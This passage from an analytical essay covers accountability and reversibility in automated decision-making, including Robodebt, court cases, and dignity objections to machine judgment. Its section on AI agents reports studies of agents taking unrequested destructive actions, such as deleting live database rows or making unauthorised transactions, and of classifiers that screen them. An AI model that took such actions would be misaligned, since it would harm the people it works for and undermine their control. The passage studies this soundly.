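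Another reply is that organisations already answer for acts that no individual controlled. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem. Companies cannot suffer, but Champagne and Tonkens point out that fining them works because the fines hurt people with a stake in the company. Simpson and Müller, whose reply Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, note that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept learning machines on similar terms, provided the machines reduce the overall risk, the risk to each person is as small as possible, and failures are as rare as is technically feasible.

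Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, and some philosophers even welcome them in tragic choices. But they object that engineers have long-established standards of care for bridges, while what counts as reasonable care for AI is still in dispute. If experts alone set the standard, they may honestly conclude that nobody did anything wrong, and the public may reasonably disagree. Organisations have also long created such gaps, even without computers. In what political theorists call the problem of many hands, so many people contribute a little to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it.

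### Four gaps and their remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore divide the responsibility gap into four separate gaps. The table applies these to the permit office and lists a possible remedy for each.

| Gap | What is missing | In the permit office | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who could have foreseen and prevented the harm | Several suppliers' systems interact and produce a refusal that none of them could have expected | Agreed standards of care, and a deliberate decision about which risks to accept |
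| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part in the outcome | The clerk cannot tell the resident why her application failed | Training, and software whose outputs the clerk can understand |
| Public accountability | Officials who can justify the decision to the public | The supplier treats the rules as a trade secret | Disclosure clauses in contracts, audits, and officials who understand the system |
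| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job | The programmer thinks fairness is the council's problem and the council thinks it is the programmer's | Clear duties before launch, with the time and authority to carry them out |

Software that explains its outputs would help the clerk but would not give anyone the power to prevent a wrongful refusal. Blame does not always require an explanation, either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission can be culpable if it kills civilians, even if nobody can explain how it chose them. This also rebuts much of Matthias's argument, because knowing that you cannot predict a machine is itself relevant knowledge. Making companies liable helps victims, but rich companies can treat damages as a running cost, and liability does not cover risky conduct that happens to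 harm nobody.

The public gap is the most relevant to government decisions. Case workers' discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, whom citizens never meet and who often work for private contractors. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how this shift disturbs an organisation's chain of authority. Managers who used to instruct front-line staff now instruct developers, who may not know the business. The managers may also be unable to state their aims as precisely as software requires. An auditor who used to ask an employee why she made a decision may now find only a system that kept no record of the reasons for it.

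### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer two conditions that can serve as a test of whether it is clear who answers for a decision. The conditions apply to the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures, not just the software.

Tracking requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The councillors adopted the permit rule so that people who live in the zone can park there. To test for tracking, the office could submit an application from the live-in carer who is registered elsewhere. If the program refuses her, the arrangement passes only if a clerk notices and corrects the refusal before it goes out.

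Tracing requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in the system's design or use meets two requirements. They must know enough about what the system can and cannot do, and they must understand that others may rightly hold them to account for the action and be able to act accordingly. The office could test this by asking the head of parking what the program will do with the carer's application. If he doesn't know, or has to ring the supplier, he does not meet the first requirement, whatever his job description says. The engineer at the supplier may know the answer but not realise that she can be held to account for what happens to the carer. The two of them together would not satisfy tracing, because one person must meet both requirements.

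An arrangement can meet either condition without the other. A program may treat everyone sensibly even though nobody in the office understands it, and an official who fully understands a program may run it knowing that it is unjust. The main difficulty is deciding whose reasons are relevant. If the finance department wants fewer permits and residents want more, tracking does not settle whom the system should follow. But the test is a much better way to find out whether anyone can answer for a decision than looking for a signature.

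### When the wrong person answers

A gap leaves nobody to blame, but people can also be blamed for automated systems over which they had limited control. Elish (2019) found this in *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of high-profile accidents. The title refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

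An Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, with a human operator on board. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person's attention through hours of uneventful driving, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

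Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, cites research suggesting that drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control of an automated car, and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. Many emergencies are over by then. He also reports that an EU border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, which leaves little time to question a computer's warning. These are examples of quasi-automation, in which a human is formally involved but has little real control. Wagner notes that rules written for fully automated decisions may not apply in such cases. An organisation can therefore avoid those rules by adding a powerless human, and can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

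### A chatbot and a tax letter

Courts have had to decide whether an organisation is responsible for what its software produces. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. According to its answer, passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

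The ruling is an example of the European Law Institute's attribution rule in practice, though a small tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. It settled liability cheaply and sensibly but provided little accountability, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official entered some details into a template system, which produced a letter accepting a payment of A$839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich paid. The tax office later demanded more interest and argued that nobody had decided to waive it. Two of the three Federal Court judges agreed. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process as well as to express it, and that the official had not made up his mind to waive anything. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning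 of a decision has to change with the way agencies now make decisions.

The dissent is more convincing from the recipient's point of view. He cannot know what the official was thinking, and an agency that sends a clear letter should not be able to withdraw it by showing that no official had consciously made the decision. But the facts were unusual because the tax office had not meant the software to decide about interest. Parliament can remove the doubt through legislation when it does intend software to decide. Australia's social security legislation, for example, treats a decision by an authorised computer program as a decision by the secretary, the department's most senior official.

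### Robodebt

That provision did not prevent Robodebt, Australia's worst failure of automated government, which ran from 2015 to 2019. Australia paid welfare benefits each fortnight based on what a person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office usually held only one income figure for the year. Robodebt spread that figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the income people had reported.

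Take someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her A$26,000 in earnings averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. She correctly reported no income while on benefits, but the calculation counted A$1,000 of income in each of those fortnights, so it looked as if the state had overpaid her 13 times. She then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier, and if she could not, the average stood.

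According to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, the scheme affected more than 440,000 people, many of them among the country's poorest. The government claimed about A$1.76 billion in false debts, close to the A$1.7 billion it had hoped to recover. It appears to have collected less than half of this, since TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* puts the debts to be repaid at just over A$720 million. In 2023, a Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and linked it to at least three suicides.

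The Commission found that officials knew about the legal problem almost from the start. In 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year nevertheless indicated that the law did not need to change. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the problem had disappeared. He rejects this finding. From 2017, members of the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions set aside debts based on averaging. An appeal could have led to a public court ruling, but the department did not appeal and kept using the method. In 2018, outside lawyers advised that the method was unlawful, and the department left their advice in draft. The practice continued until a court case in 2019.

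Accountability failed because the tribunal asked the right questions and passed judgement, but the officials in charge faced no consequences. Tracking also failed, because the most important fact, what a person had earned in a given fortnight, could not affect the result unless she proved it herself. The case does not show a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, since the software learned nothing, anyone could have predicted its results with pencil and paper, and several people had the knowledge and power to stop it.

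The government settled a class action in 2020 by agreeing to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation. The victims went back to court after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. The Independent puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion. Most of that is debts people never owed, which the government cancelled or refunded. The two compensation payments come to A$587 million, or about A$1,300 per person if split equally among 440,000 people.

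Taxpayers bear that cost. Cassandra Goldie, head of the Australian Council of Social Service, complained in 2025 that those who designed and authorised the scheme had not been held to account. Her complaint is broadly fair, though there had been some consequences by then. In 2024, a public service inquiry found that twelve current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times, but it could recommend fines or demotions only for those still in the service. In 2025, the National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, having earlier refused.

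The Royal Commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with clear routes of review, publicly available explanations and independent scrutiny. The government accepted this in 2023 and began consulting on it in 2024. Separately, from 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and personal information. This will help people find out that software was involved, but the amendment does not specify who has to answer for the result.

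### Is a named officer enough?

Robodebt had a responsible minister and departmental secretaries, and the computer's decisions were attributed by statute to a specified officer. On paper, it would have met the accountability requirements of most schemes in the previous section, including Canada's requirement for approval by a senior official. Naming an officer meets the criterion formally but does not show whether that officer can or will answer for the decision. It is still worth doing, because without a name the resident with the towed car does not know where to start.

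An organisation could check this before launch by giving the officer a few refused applications and asking them to explain the refusals, without the supplier's help, in terms the applicants would understand. It should also establish whether the officer can suspend the system the same day, and who outside the department will hear about it if a tribunal keeps overturning the system's decisions. Even a senior officer who cannot explain or stop the system is a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for decisions they did not control. An officer who can do both but reports only to people who want the scheme to continue is in much the same position as the officials who ran Robodebt.

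An office staffed by busy clerks would often fail this check too, and nobody may connect one clerk's mistake with the same mistake by a colleague. Robodebt used a uniform method, so challenging one debt could discredit hundreds of thousands. Automation can therefore make accountability easier if the organisation keeps records and somebody outside it has the power to act on them. If no officer passes the check, there is a good case for making accountability a precondition for delegating the decision and limiting the software to preparatory work until then. The case is stronger because the usual remedy is fairly easy, which is to give someone the knowledge and authority that their title already implies.

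## Can the harm be undone in time?

An officer who can explain a faulty system and switch it off can prevent further mistakes, but this does not help the people it has already harmed. If an office can easily correct errors afterwards, it can let software make the decisions. Otherwise, somebody has to find the errors before the decisions take effect.

### Cancelling, restoring and compensating

In the case of the resident whose car was towed, the head of parking can cancel the refusal at once, but this changes only the record. Returning the car and refunding the fee takes longer and roughly restores her situation. If she has lost her job in the meantime, the council can only compensate her for the loss. An organisation that calls a decision reversible may mean only that it can cancel the decision.

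Engineers who build AI agents need a precise definition of "irreversible" because the software must determine when to ask for permission. Their definitions differ mainly in how they treat compensation. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course during a task, counts an action as irreversible only if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. *POLAR* (2026), a method for stopping risky actions by agents, scores compensation lower than an exact reversal and deducts more when the remaining loss is larger. This deduction is an improvement, because a payment for a lost job leaves much more harm unrepaired than a refund for a hotel booking does. If an action can be reversed only under some condition, such as before a deadline, *POLAR* gives it full credit while the condition holds and none afterwards.

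*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from a small company in Singapore, puts restoration and compensation in separate classes and suggests a degree of autonomy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | What the agent may do | In the permit office |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act | Looks up an address |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved version, if nobody outside has seen the change | Act, then notify | Rewrites a draft letter |
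| Compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Charges the wrong fee, which the office can refund |
| Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Has a car towed |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Never act alone | Sends a medical certificate to a stranger |

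Under this scheme, the earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, whoever made the change already has the authority to reverse it without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. A log of every change is therefore not enough, because it doesn't give anyone the authority to reverse a change, and outsiders may already have seen or acted on it.

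Under the requirement about outsiders, preparing a step often counts as reversible even when taking it does not. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email as reversible and sending it outside the organisation as irreversible. This distinction helps with delegation, because software can do all the drafting. But a decision about a person is meant to have effects outside the office, so exact restoration is rarely possible once somebody has acted on it. It then matters how closely and how soon a correction can restore the earlier situation.

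### Four conditions for a real remedy

In practice, a decision is reversible only if someone notices the error, someone can contest it, the correction comes before the harm becomes permanent, and the burden of correcting it is bearable.

Suppose a housing association uses software to end tenancies for unpaid rent. The association credits one tenant's payments to the wrong account, and the software ends her tenancy. The association notifies her by letter, and she appeals at once, free of charge. The appeal panel takes ten weeks to find in her favour, but the association relets empty flats after six. The panel can still cancel the termination, but a family with a valid lease now lives in her flat. Three of the conditions held and the decision remained formally reversible, but the correction came four weeks too late.

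Waghmare and Sufi found a smaller version of this problem in text files. In their tests, an agent changed a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's change but also erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. Merging the versions kept the colleague's edit, but when both edits fell on the same line, the procedure changed nothing and left the conflict for someone to resolve. These were small constructed tests, but the same thing happens with flats. Other people build on a mistaken decision, so reversing it becomes harder every week and may harm someone who did nothing wrong.

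Timing is often fairly easy to fix. The association could keep a flat empty whenever the former tenant appeals, which would cost it about four weeks' rent in this case. The other conditions can be harder to meet. A tenant knows that she has lost her home, but a job applicant whom software ranks 300th can't tell that it misread her CV, and the employer never meets her. The right to contest a Robodebt debt was of little use to anyone who no longer had the payslips to disprove it. The cost also has to be bearable for the person affected, and someone who would have to pay a lawyer 500 euros to recover a 60-euro fine probably won't appeal.

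An organisation should also test its correction procedure before relying on it. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in their Chromium and Firefox set-ups but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor came back in none of them. So whether closing a tab was reversible depended on details most users would never think about. The housing association could run a similar test by ending a fictitious tenancy and timing how long it takes to correct every record, including any passed to a credit agency.

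### Small errors in large numbers

A benefits agency that makes a million automated decisions a month and gets one in a hundred wrong makes 10,000 errors a month. If everyone affected appeals and the appeals office can correct 2,000 cases a month, the backlog grows by 8,000 a month. After a year it reaches 96,000, and the next person to appeal waits four years. Even if each error would take only an hour to correct, there are too many to correct in time.

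If the software were wrong only once in a thousand decisions, the same office would have no backlog. An agency can compare the errors it expects each month with the number it can correct, and limit the number of automated decisions accordingly. Scale matters even without a backlog, because a delay that most people can cope with will ruin a few. If one in a thousand of those 10,000 errors leads to an eviction before anyone corrects it, the agency causes ten evictions a month.

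On the other hand, an office can correct many cases at once when they share the same mistake, as the Australian government eventually did with Robodebt. The refunds came years late, and too late for some of the victims, even though a false debt looks easier to reverse than most harms.

### The value of waiting

If a mistake can't be corrected in time, it may be better to wait and learn more before acting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this choice for wilderness that development would permanently destroy, when nobody yet knows how much people will value it intact. Waiting lets the owners use what they learn to decide whether to build. Preserving the land therefore has an extra value, known as quasi-option value, even if people are not averse to risk. A simple comparison of expected benefits leaves this value out. The economist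 Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

The same reasoning applies to a review before an automated decision takes effect. Suppose a decision gains 100 if it is right and permanently loses 1,000 if it is wrong, with a 5% chance of error. The expected value of acting now is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Because this is more than zero, the software could go ahead under a simple expected-value test.

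A review that costs 10 and catches every error without rejecting any correct decisions would make the value 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85, because the errors it catches bring neither a gain nor a loss. If the office could instead undo an error for a loss of 100, acting now would be worth 95 − 5 = 90 with equally accurate software, so the review would not be worthwhile.

Real reviews miss some errors. If this one catches only 60% of them in the irreversible case, 2% of decisions still go wrong, and the value is 95 − 20 − 10 = 65.

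| | Act now | Review first |
|---|---|---|
| An error loses 1,000 for good; the review catches every error | 45 | 85 |
| An error can be undone for a loss of 100; the review catches every error | 90 | 85 |
| An error loses 1,000 for good; the review catches 60% of errors | 45 | 65 |

In general, a review is worthwhile if the chance of error, multiplied by the share of errors it catches and the loss from each, exceeds its cost. If an error causes a permanent loss of 1,000, this review must catch more than 20% of errors to be worthwhile. If it catches all of them, it is worthwhile whenever an error causes a loss of more than 200, so a review may also be justified when an error can be undone only at great expense. Rejecting correct decisions makes a review less valuable, since each rejection forgoes a gain of 100. The review that catches 60% of errors is worth 20 more than acting now, but it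 loses this advantage if it rejects more than about 21% of correct decisions.

The calculation treats the loss of 1,000 as something that gains elsewhere can offset, which many people would not accept for a death. It also gives waiting a value, but waiting has value only if somebody learns something from it. The irreversibility effect is clearest for all-or-nothing choices and can fail for choices of degree, such as how much land to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails if people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. Decisions about individuals, such as whether to end a tenancy, are mostly all or nothing, so this complication matters less for them.

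### How often do AI systems get irreversible work?

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude from two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran the analysis, and a language model labelled the conversations. The model first judged whether the outcome of each task was fully reversible (such as deleting a draft), partially reversible (retracting an internal memo) or irreversible (submitting a legal filing). It then judged how widely others would see the outcome and how much damage an error would do, and assigned a tier based on all three judgements.

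| Tier | Typical task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Fully reversible, private and without lasting consequences | 20% |
| Operational | Partially reversible or limited to an internal team | 24% |
| Consequential | Affects outsiders, is difficult to undo or has a high internal impact | 44% |
| High-stakes | Irreversible, or has a major public, financial or legal impact | 12% |

Another 34% of conversations involved no task to assess, and the shares in the table appear to exclude them. If so, high-stakes tasks make up about 8% of all conversations. This fits the 19,447 conversations that a separate screening question identified as high-stakes. The proportion was highest in legal and financial guidance, at about 24%.

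People bring serious work to chatbots, but the figures don't measure how much of it is irreversible. A task can reach the top tier because a lot of money is involved, even if somebody could undo it, and Shao and colleagues do not report the irreversibility judgements separately. The chatbot also may not take the final step, as when it helps with a contract that a person then signs. Users led 72% of the conversations, and the share who used the output unchanged fell from 21% for ephemeral tasks to 13% for high-stakes ones. The study leaves out agents, such as Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, which can act directly.

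Using a model to classify the conversations adds more uncertainty. The researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations for each question, taken from another collection. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers refined the instructions until the labels always matched. Perfect agreement on the conversations used for tuning is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on 250,000 others, which privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking directly. The model's labels are also based only on the conversation, so they can't account for outside facts that reversibility depends on, such as whether the user kept a backup or whether the court allows corrections to a filing.

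Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by an agent, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude classed 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as apparently irreversible, for example sending an email to a customer. The rate is low partly because the study counts individual calls. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, where a job can involve hundreds of small edits. An agent that makes 500 calls, four of which send emails to customers, also has a rate of 0.8%. Anthropic looked at each call in isolation, so it could not see harm that builds up over several reversible steps. It also could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

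Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on programming sessions that the company's safety system had flagged in May and June. A model graded the harm in each session from 0, for a fully reversible change to local files, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, actions that users had not explicitly asked for were graded 7 or higher, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% in auto mode, where an automated classifier checks the actions instead. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, they don't give the rate in ordinary use, and the scale mixes severity with irreversibility. The two groups of users may also have differed, and Anthropic was promoting the feature.

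In a related experiment by Anthropic, paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. With the numbers in the worked example, a review would be well worth having at the classifier's success rate, but not at the testers'.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests of browsing and office work, Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions or deletions that lose data. The comparison indicates progress but does not show how often either model does lasting damage in use.

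Agents could take irreversible actions much more often than they now appear to. Waghmare and Sufi class 115 of the 536 agent tools in their draft register, or 21%, as irreversible. Their definition differs from Anthropic's, so their percentage is not directly comparable with Anthropic's. The rate at which agents now take irreversible actions depends on what people ask them to do, and it could rise quickly if more agents work in customer service or finance.

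### When waiting does the harm

Inaction can be as irreversible as action. If a disabled man waits four months for somebody to approve care at home, he may have a fall and never walk again. An office that looks only at the consequences of acting will overlook the harm from this delay. In the worked example, suppose waiting for the perfect review causes a permanent loss of 1,000 in 5% of cases. The value of reviewing first then falls from 85 to 35, which is less than the 45 from acting at once. If the loss occurred in 4% of cases, the two options would be equal.

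This objection is correct, but it is a reason to apply the criterion to both options, not to drop it. Arrow and Fisher's argument gives extra value to whichever option leaves the other one open, which is not always delay. For home care, that option is usually to start now, since the council can stop the care next month if the man turns out not to qualify. Outside emergencies, a provisional step like this is often available. Reversibility therefore supports fully automating approvals but counts against doing so for refusals, so the council could let software approve applications immediately and pass every likely refusal to a caseworker.

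However, a provisional payment is reversible only from the agency's side. Someone who has spent the money on rent may be unable to pay it back, and demanding repayment could do more harm than a refusal would have. The agency should therefore absorb the cost of its wrong approvals, at least when the applicant was honest, and include that cost when it compares the options.

### Who decides what counts as restored?

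People also disagree about whether a correction has restored what was lost. Waghmare and Sufi tested their labels by having one of them review 150 tools. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft register, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. These figures do not measure independent agreement, because the reviewer was a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed. The mismatches arose partly from different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it. If it is this hard to agree about software tools, it will be harder to agree about a lost year at school.

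Much of this disagreement comes from vague promises. An organisation can reduce it by writing down before launch what it will restore, by when, who will do it and who will pay. For example, the housing association might promise to return a wrongly evicted tenant to the same flat within two weeks, at its own expense, and anyone could then check whether it did.

People will still sometimes disagree about whether harm has been undone. If the association finds the tenant a similar flat in another district, it may consider the matter closed, while her son, who has had to change schools, does not. The association has an interest in concluding that the harm has been undone, so the people affected should have more say in that judgment. When nobody knows whether the harm can be undone, it is safer to assume that it will last, even though this will lead to some unnecessary reviews.

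### Does reversibility favour the status quo?

Requiring caution before irreversible steps may protect existing arrangements, including bad ones. Suppose clerks wrongly refuse one applicant in ten and a new program would wrongly refuse one in twenty. In an office that handles 10,000 applications a month, each month of deliberation causes 500 extra wrongful refusals. Those applicants are unlikely to blame the delay, because people don't appeal against an office's failure to introduce a program.

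Cautious rules also interrupt a lot of harmless work. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded agent runs in which nothing was wrong, and the rules would have required approval 1,904 times. A cruder rule that requires approval before any change would have done so 1,895 times, so grading actions by reversibility saved no interruptions. Their rules covered all 29 harmful actions that they could trace in other runs, while the cruder rule covered 18, but the whole difference came from treating reading a web page as a possible way to leak data.

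The criterion applies both to the clerks' mistakes and to the way an office introduces the software. An office that gives the program a tenth of its cases for three months can go back to the clerks at any time, but one that dismisses the clerks and closes the paper route can't go back for years, if at all. Postponing the program without a trial or a date for deciding has little quasi-option value, because nobody learns anything in the meantime. The reasons for waiting therefore usually support starting small. Where even a single error would be irreversible, as with evictions, the office can run the program on current cases without acting on its output and compare the results with the clerks' decisions before anyone is evicted.

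## Does it wrong a person to be judged by a machine?

Suppose the permit program refuses a woman because she lives outside the zone. The refusal is correct, the head of parking can explain it, and the council would reverse it at once if she moved into the zone. Few people would think the council had wronged her by leaving the decision to software. But many would object if a program sentenced her to six years in prison, even if every judge in the country would have passed the same sentence. Since the sentence is right, they must be objecting to something other than the result, and they usually say that being sentenced by a program violates her dignity.

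### Four claims made in the name of dignity

People who raise this objection may be making any of four claims, and the remedy depends on which one they mean.

| Claim | The person's complaint | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction to data | "They took a few entries in a file for the whole of me" | Using the facts that matter to the decision, and not treating them as a verdict on someone's character |
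| Hearing and reasons | "Nobody listened to me or told me why" | A chance to respond that can change the result, and reasons the person can dispute |
| Individual consideration | "They refused me because of what other people did" | Evidence about this person's own conduct or situation |
| Moral weight | "Nobody who understood what this means for me decided it" | A human being who grasps the stakes and makes the decision their own |

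A decision can meet one of these claims but not another. A multiple-choice driving theory test turns candidates into a number and gives them no hearing, but it judges each of them on their own answers. A judge who listens to a defendant all day and then takes the sentence from a table of reoffending rates has given him a hearing but little individual consideration. Only the claim about moral weight requires a human by definition. Software could partly meet the other three, and a human official can fail to meet any of the four.

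### From a French law to the "data shadow"

France's January 1978 law on computing, files and freedoms was an early legal response to the complaint about data. When a decision involved assessing a person's conduct, courts could not base it on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Public offices and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for the decision. The law also let people find out and dispute the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

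The EU's data protection directive of 1995 extended a similar rule to all member states. It gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. When the European Commission proposed the rule in 1990, it worried that powerful institutions would decide on the basis of a person's "data shadow", and that people would lose the ability to influence decisions that matter to them. The second concern is about being heard. Article 22 of the present data protection regulation, which replaced the directive's rule in 2018, still does not separate it from the first.

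The French rule would not have applied to the permit program, which checks an address and does not assess anyone's conduct. This is a sensible limit, because every office procedure reduces people to data. A clerk who looks up the same entry in the register gets no more information about the applicant than the program does, and most applicants would not want the council to have more. The reduction becomes objectionable when an office leaves out relevant facts or treats a score as a description of what someone is like.

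The claim to a hearing is much older than computers. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that deciding about a person differs from deciding what to do with a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because the person has a view of the matter and can put it forward. If that is the point of a hearing, what the person says must be able to change the result, so a box for "other comments" that has no effect on the outcome doesn't count. Software that takes a statement into account might count, and a language model can ask follow-up questions at any hour. But it is hard to know whether the reasons the model gives are the ones that produced its decision, because it can write a fluent justification for either outcome.

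### Judged by other people's results

England's school-leaving grades in 2020 show what people mean by individual consideration. Exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, so the regulator asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. For larger classes, an algorithm then assigned grades based mainly on the ranking and the school's past results. It lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' estimates. The best student at a school with weak past results could miss the top grade however much she knew. The government abandoned the algorithm's grades within days.

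The legal scholar Ulgen, in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, objects that this grading reduced students to "mere statistics" without applying human judgement. The regulator used the algorithm because teachers' estimates were much more generous than earlier exam results, and accepting them would be unfair to students in other years. The algorithm may well have produced a more realistic national spread of grades. But this does not answer the student, who wanted somebody to apply the ordinary standard to her own work, not make an exception for her.

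In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Susienka (2026) defends this claim in general terms. She wants a judgment about her own case, "not a report about people like me in certain limited respects". She also writes that we can learn nothing about any individual case from probability, which goes too far. If nine in ten patients with certain symptoms have appendicitis, that is an excellent reason to examine the next one for it. Human experts generalise as well, often from fewer cases and without noticing. So individual consideration can't mean judging without generalisations. A more workable version requires an office to look for direct evidence about the person when such evidence exists and the stakes justify the effort of getting it. In 2020, there were no exam papers to provide that evidence.

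### Does a judge owe a human decision?

Susienka's main argument, which concerns moral weight, is that handing certain decisions to a machine would degrade people even if it always reached the same conclusions as human experts. In her examples, the people who would otherwise decide already have duties to those affected. A doctor owes care to her patients, a judge owes justice and respect to the defendant, and citizens share responsibility for the rules they impose on one another.

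Susienka relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect that people can claim as human moral agents, whatever they have achieved. When someone goes to prison for life or loses cover for a life-saving treatment, recognition respect requires another person to endorse that judgment, knowing what it will do to this particular life, and to communicate it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, an AI system can't do this because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share the vulnerability of the person it judges. An official who merely reads out the system's result doesn't do it either. Her concern differs from a responsibility gap because it is about decisions that turn out to be correct, for which nobody is to blame.

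She adds that outsourcing also harms the people who used to decide. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself may start to ask whether the law is right, and a country whose judges never face that question may stop asking it. She concludes from these arguments that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should deliberate about which ones.

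The argument is persuasive about what a good judge provides, but a right to a human decision does not guarantee a good judge. A magistrate who hears forty cases in a morning may bear very little of the weight of each decision. Susienka could answer that the defendant can at least reproach the magistrate, while reproaching a program makes no sense. That difference is real, but it may be little comfort to a defendant who has been jailed.

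The argument is simplest when a human and a machine would make the same decisions, because using a human then only takes more time and money. If judges wrongly imprisoned three people in a hundred and a machine only one, giving all hundred the recognition of a human decision would mean wrongly imprisoning two more of them. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, but she doesn't say how much more accurate it would have to be to justify using it.

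### Weapons that choose their targets

Critics of autonomous weapons apply the same argument to the most extreme case. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity" (quoted in *Autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross). In his view, a machine cannot see its target as a unique human being and spare them for that reason. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that killing someone is arbitrary if no human has deliberated about whether it is justified, however accurate the weapon. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Symons's *Banning killer robots*, adds that the algorithms would turn human lives into numerical values and so reduce the targets to objects.

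Heyns's argument is stronger for policing than for war. A police officer may normally shoot only someone who poses a serious threat, so the officer has to judge that person's conduct. The law of war lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers simply because they belong to the other side's forces. Even human attackers give these enemies no hearing and little individual consideration. On the battlefield, the dignity argument therefore depends mostly on whether somebody bears the moral burden of each killing.

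Existing weapons pose a difficulty for the argument that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, because a landmine cannot consider its victims either and an artillery crew may never see the people it kills. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, accepts that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways but finds that other weapons and technologies do so too. Because the concept is also ambiguous, she advises opponents not to rely on it alone. They can also argue that the machines cannot comply with the law of war, that humans need to keep meaningful control, or that such weapons make wars more likely. Lim, in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, similarly argues that merely asserting that the weapons threaten dignity assumes what needs proving.

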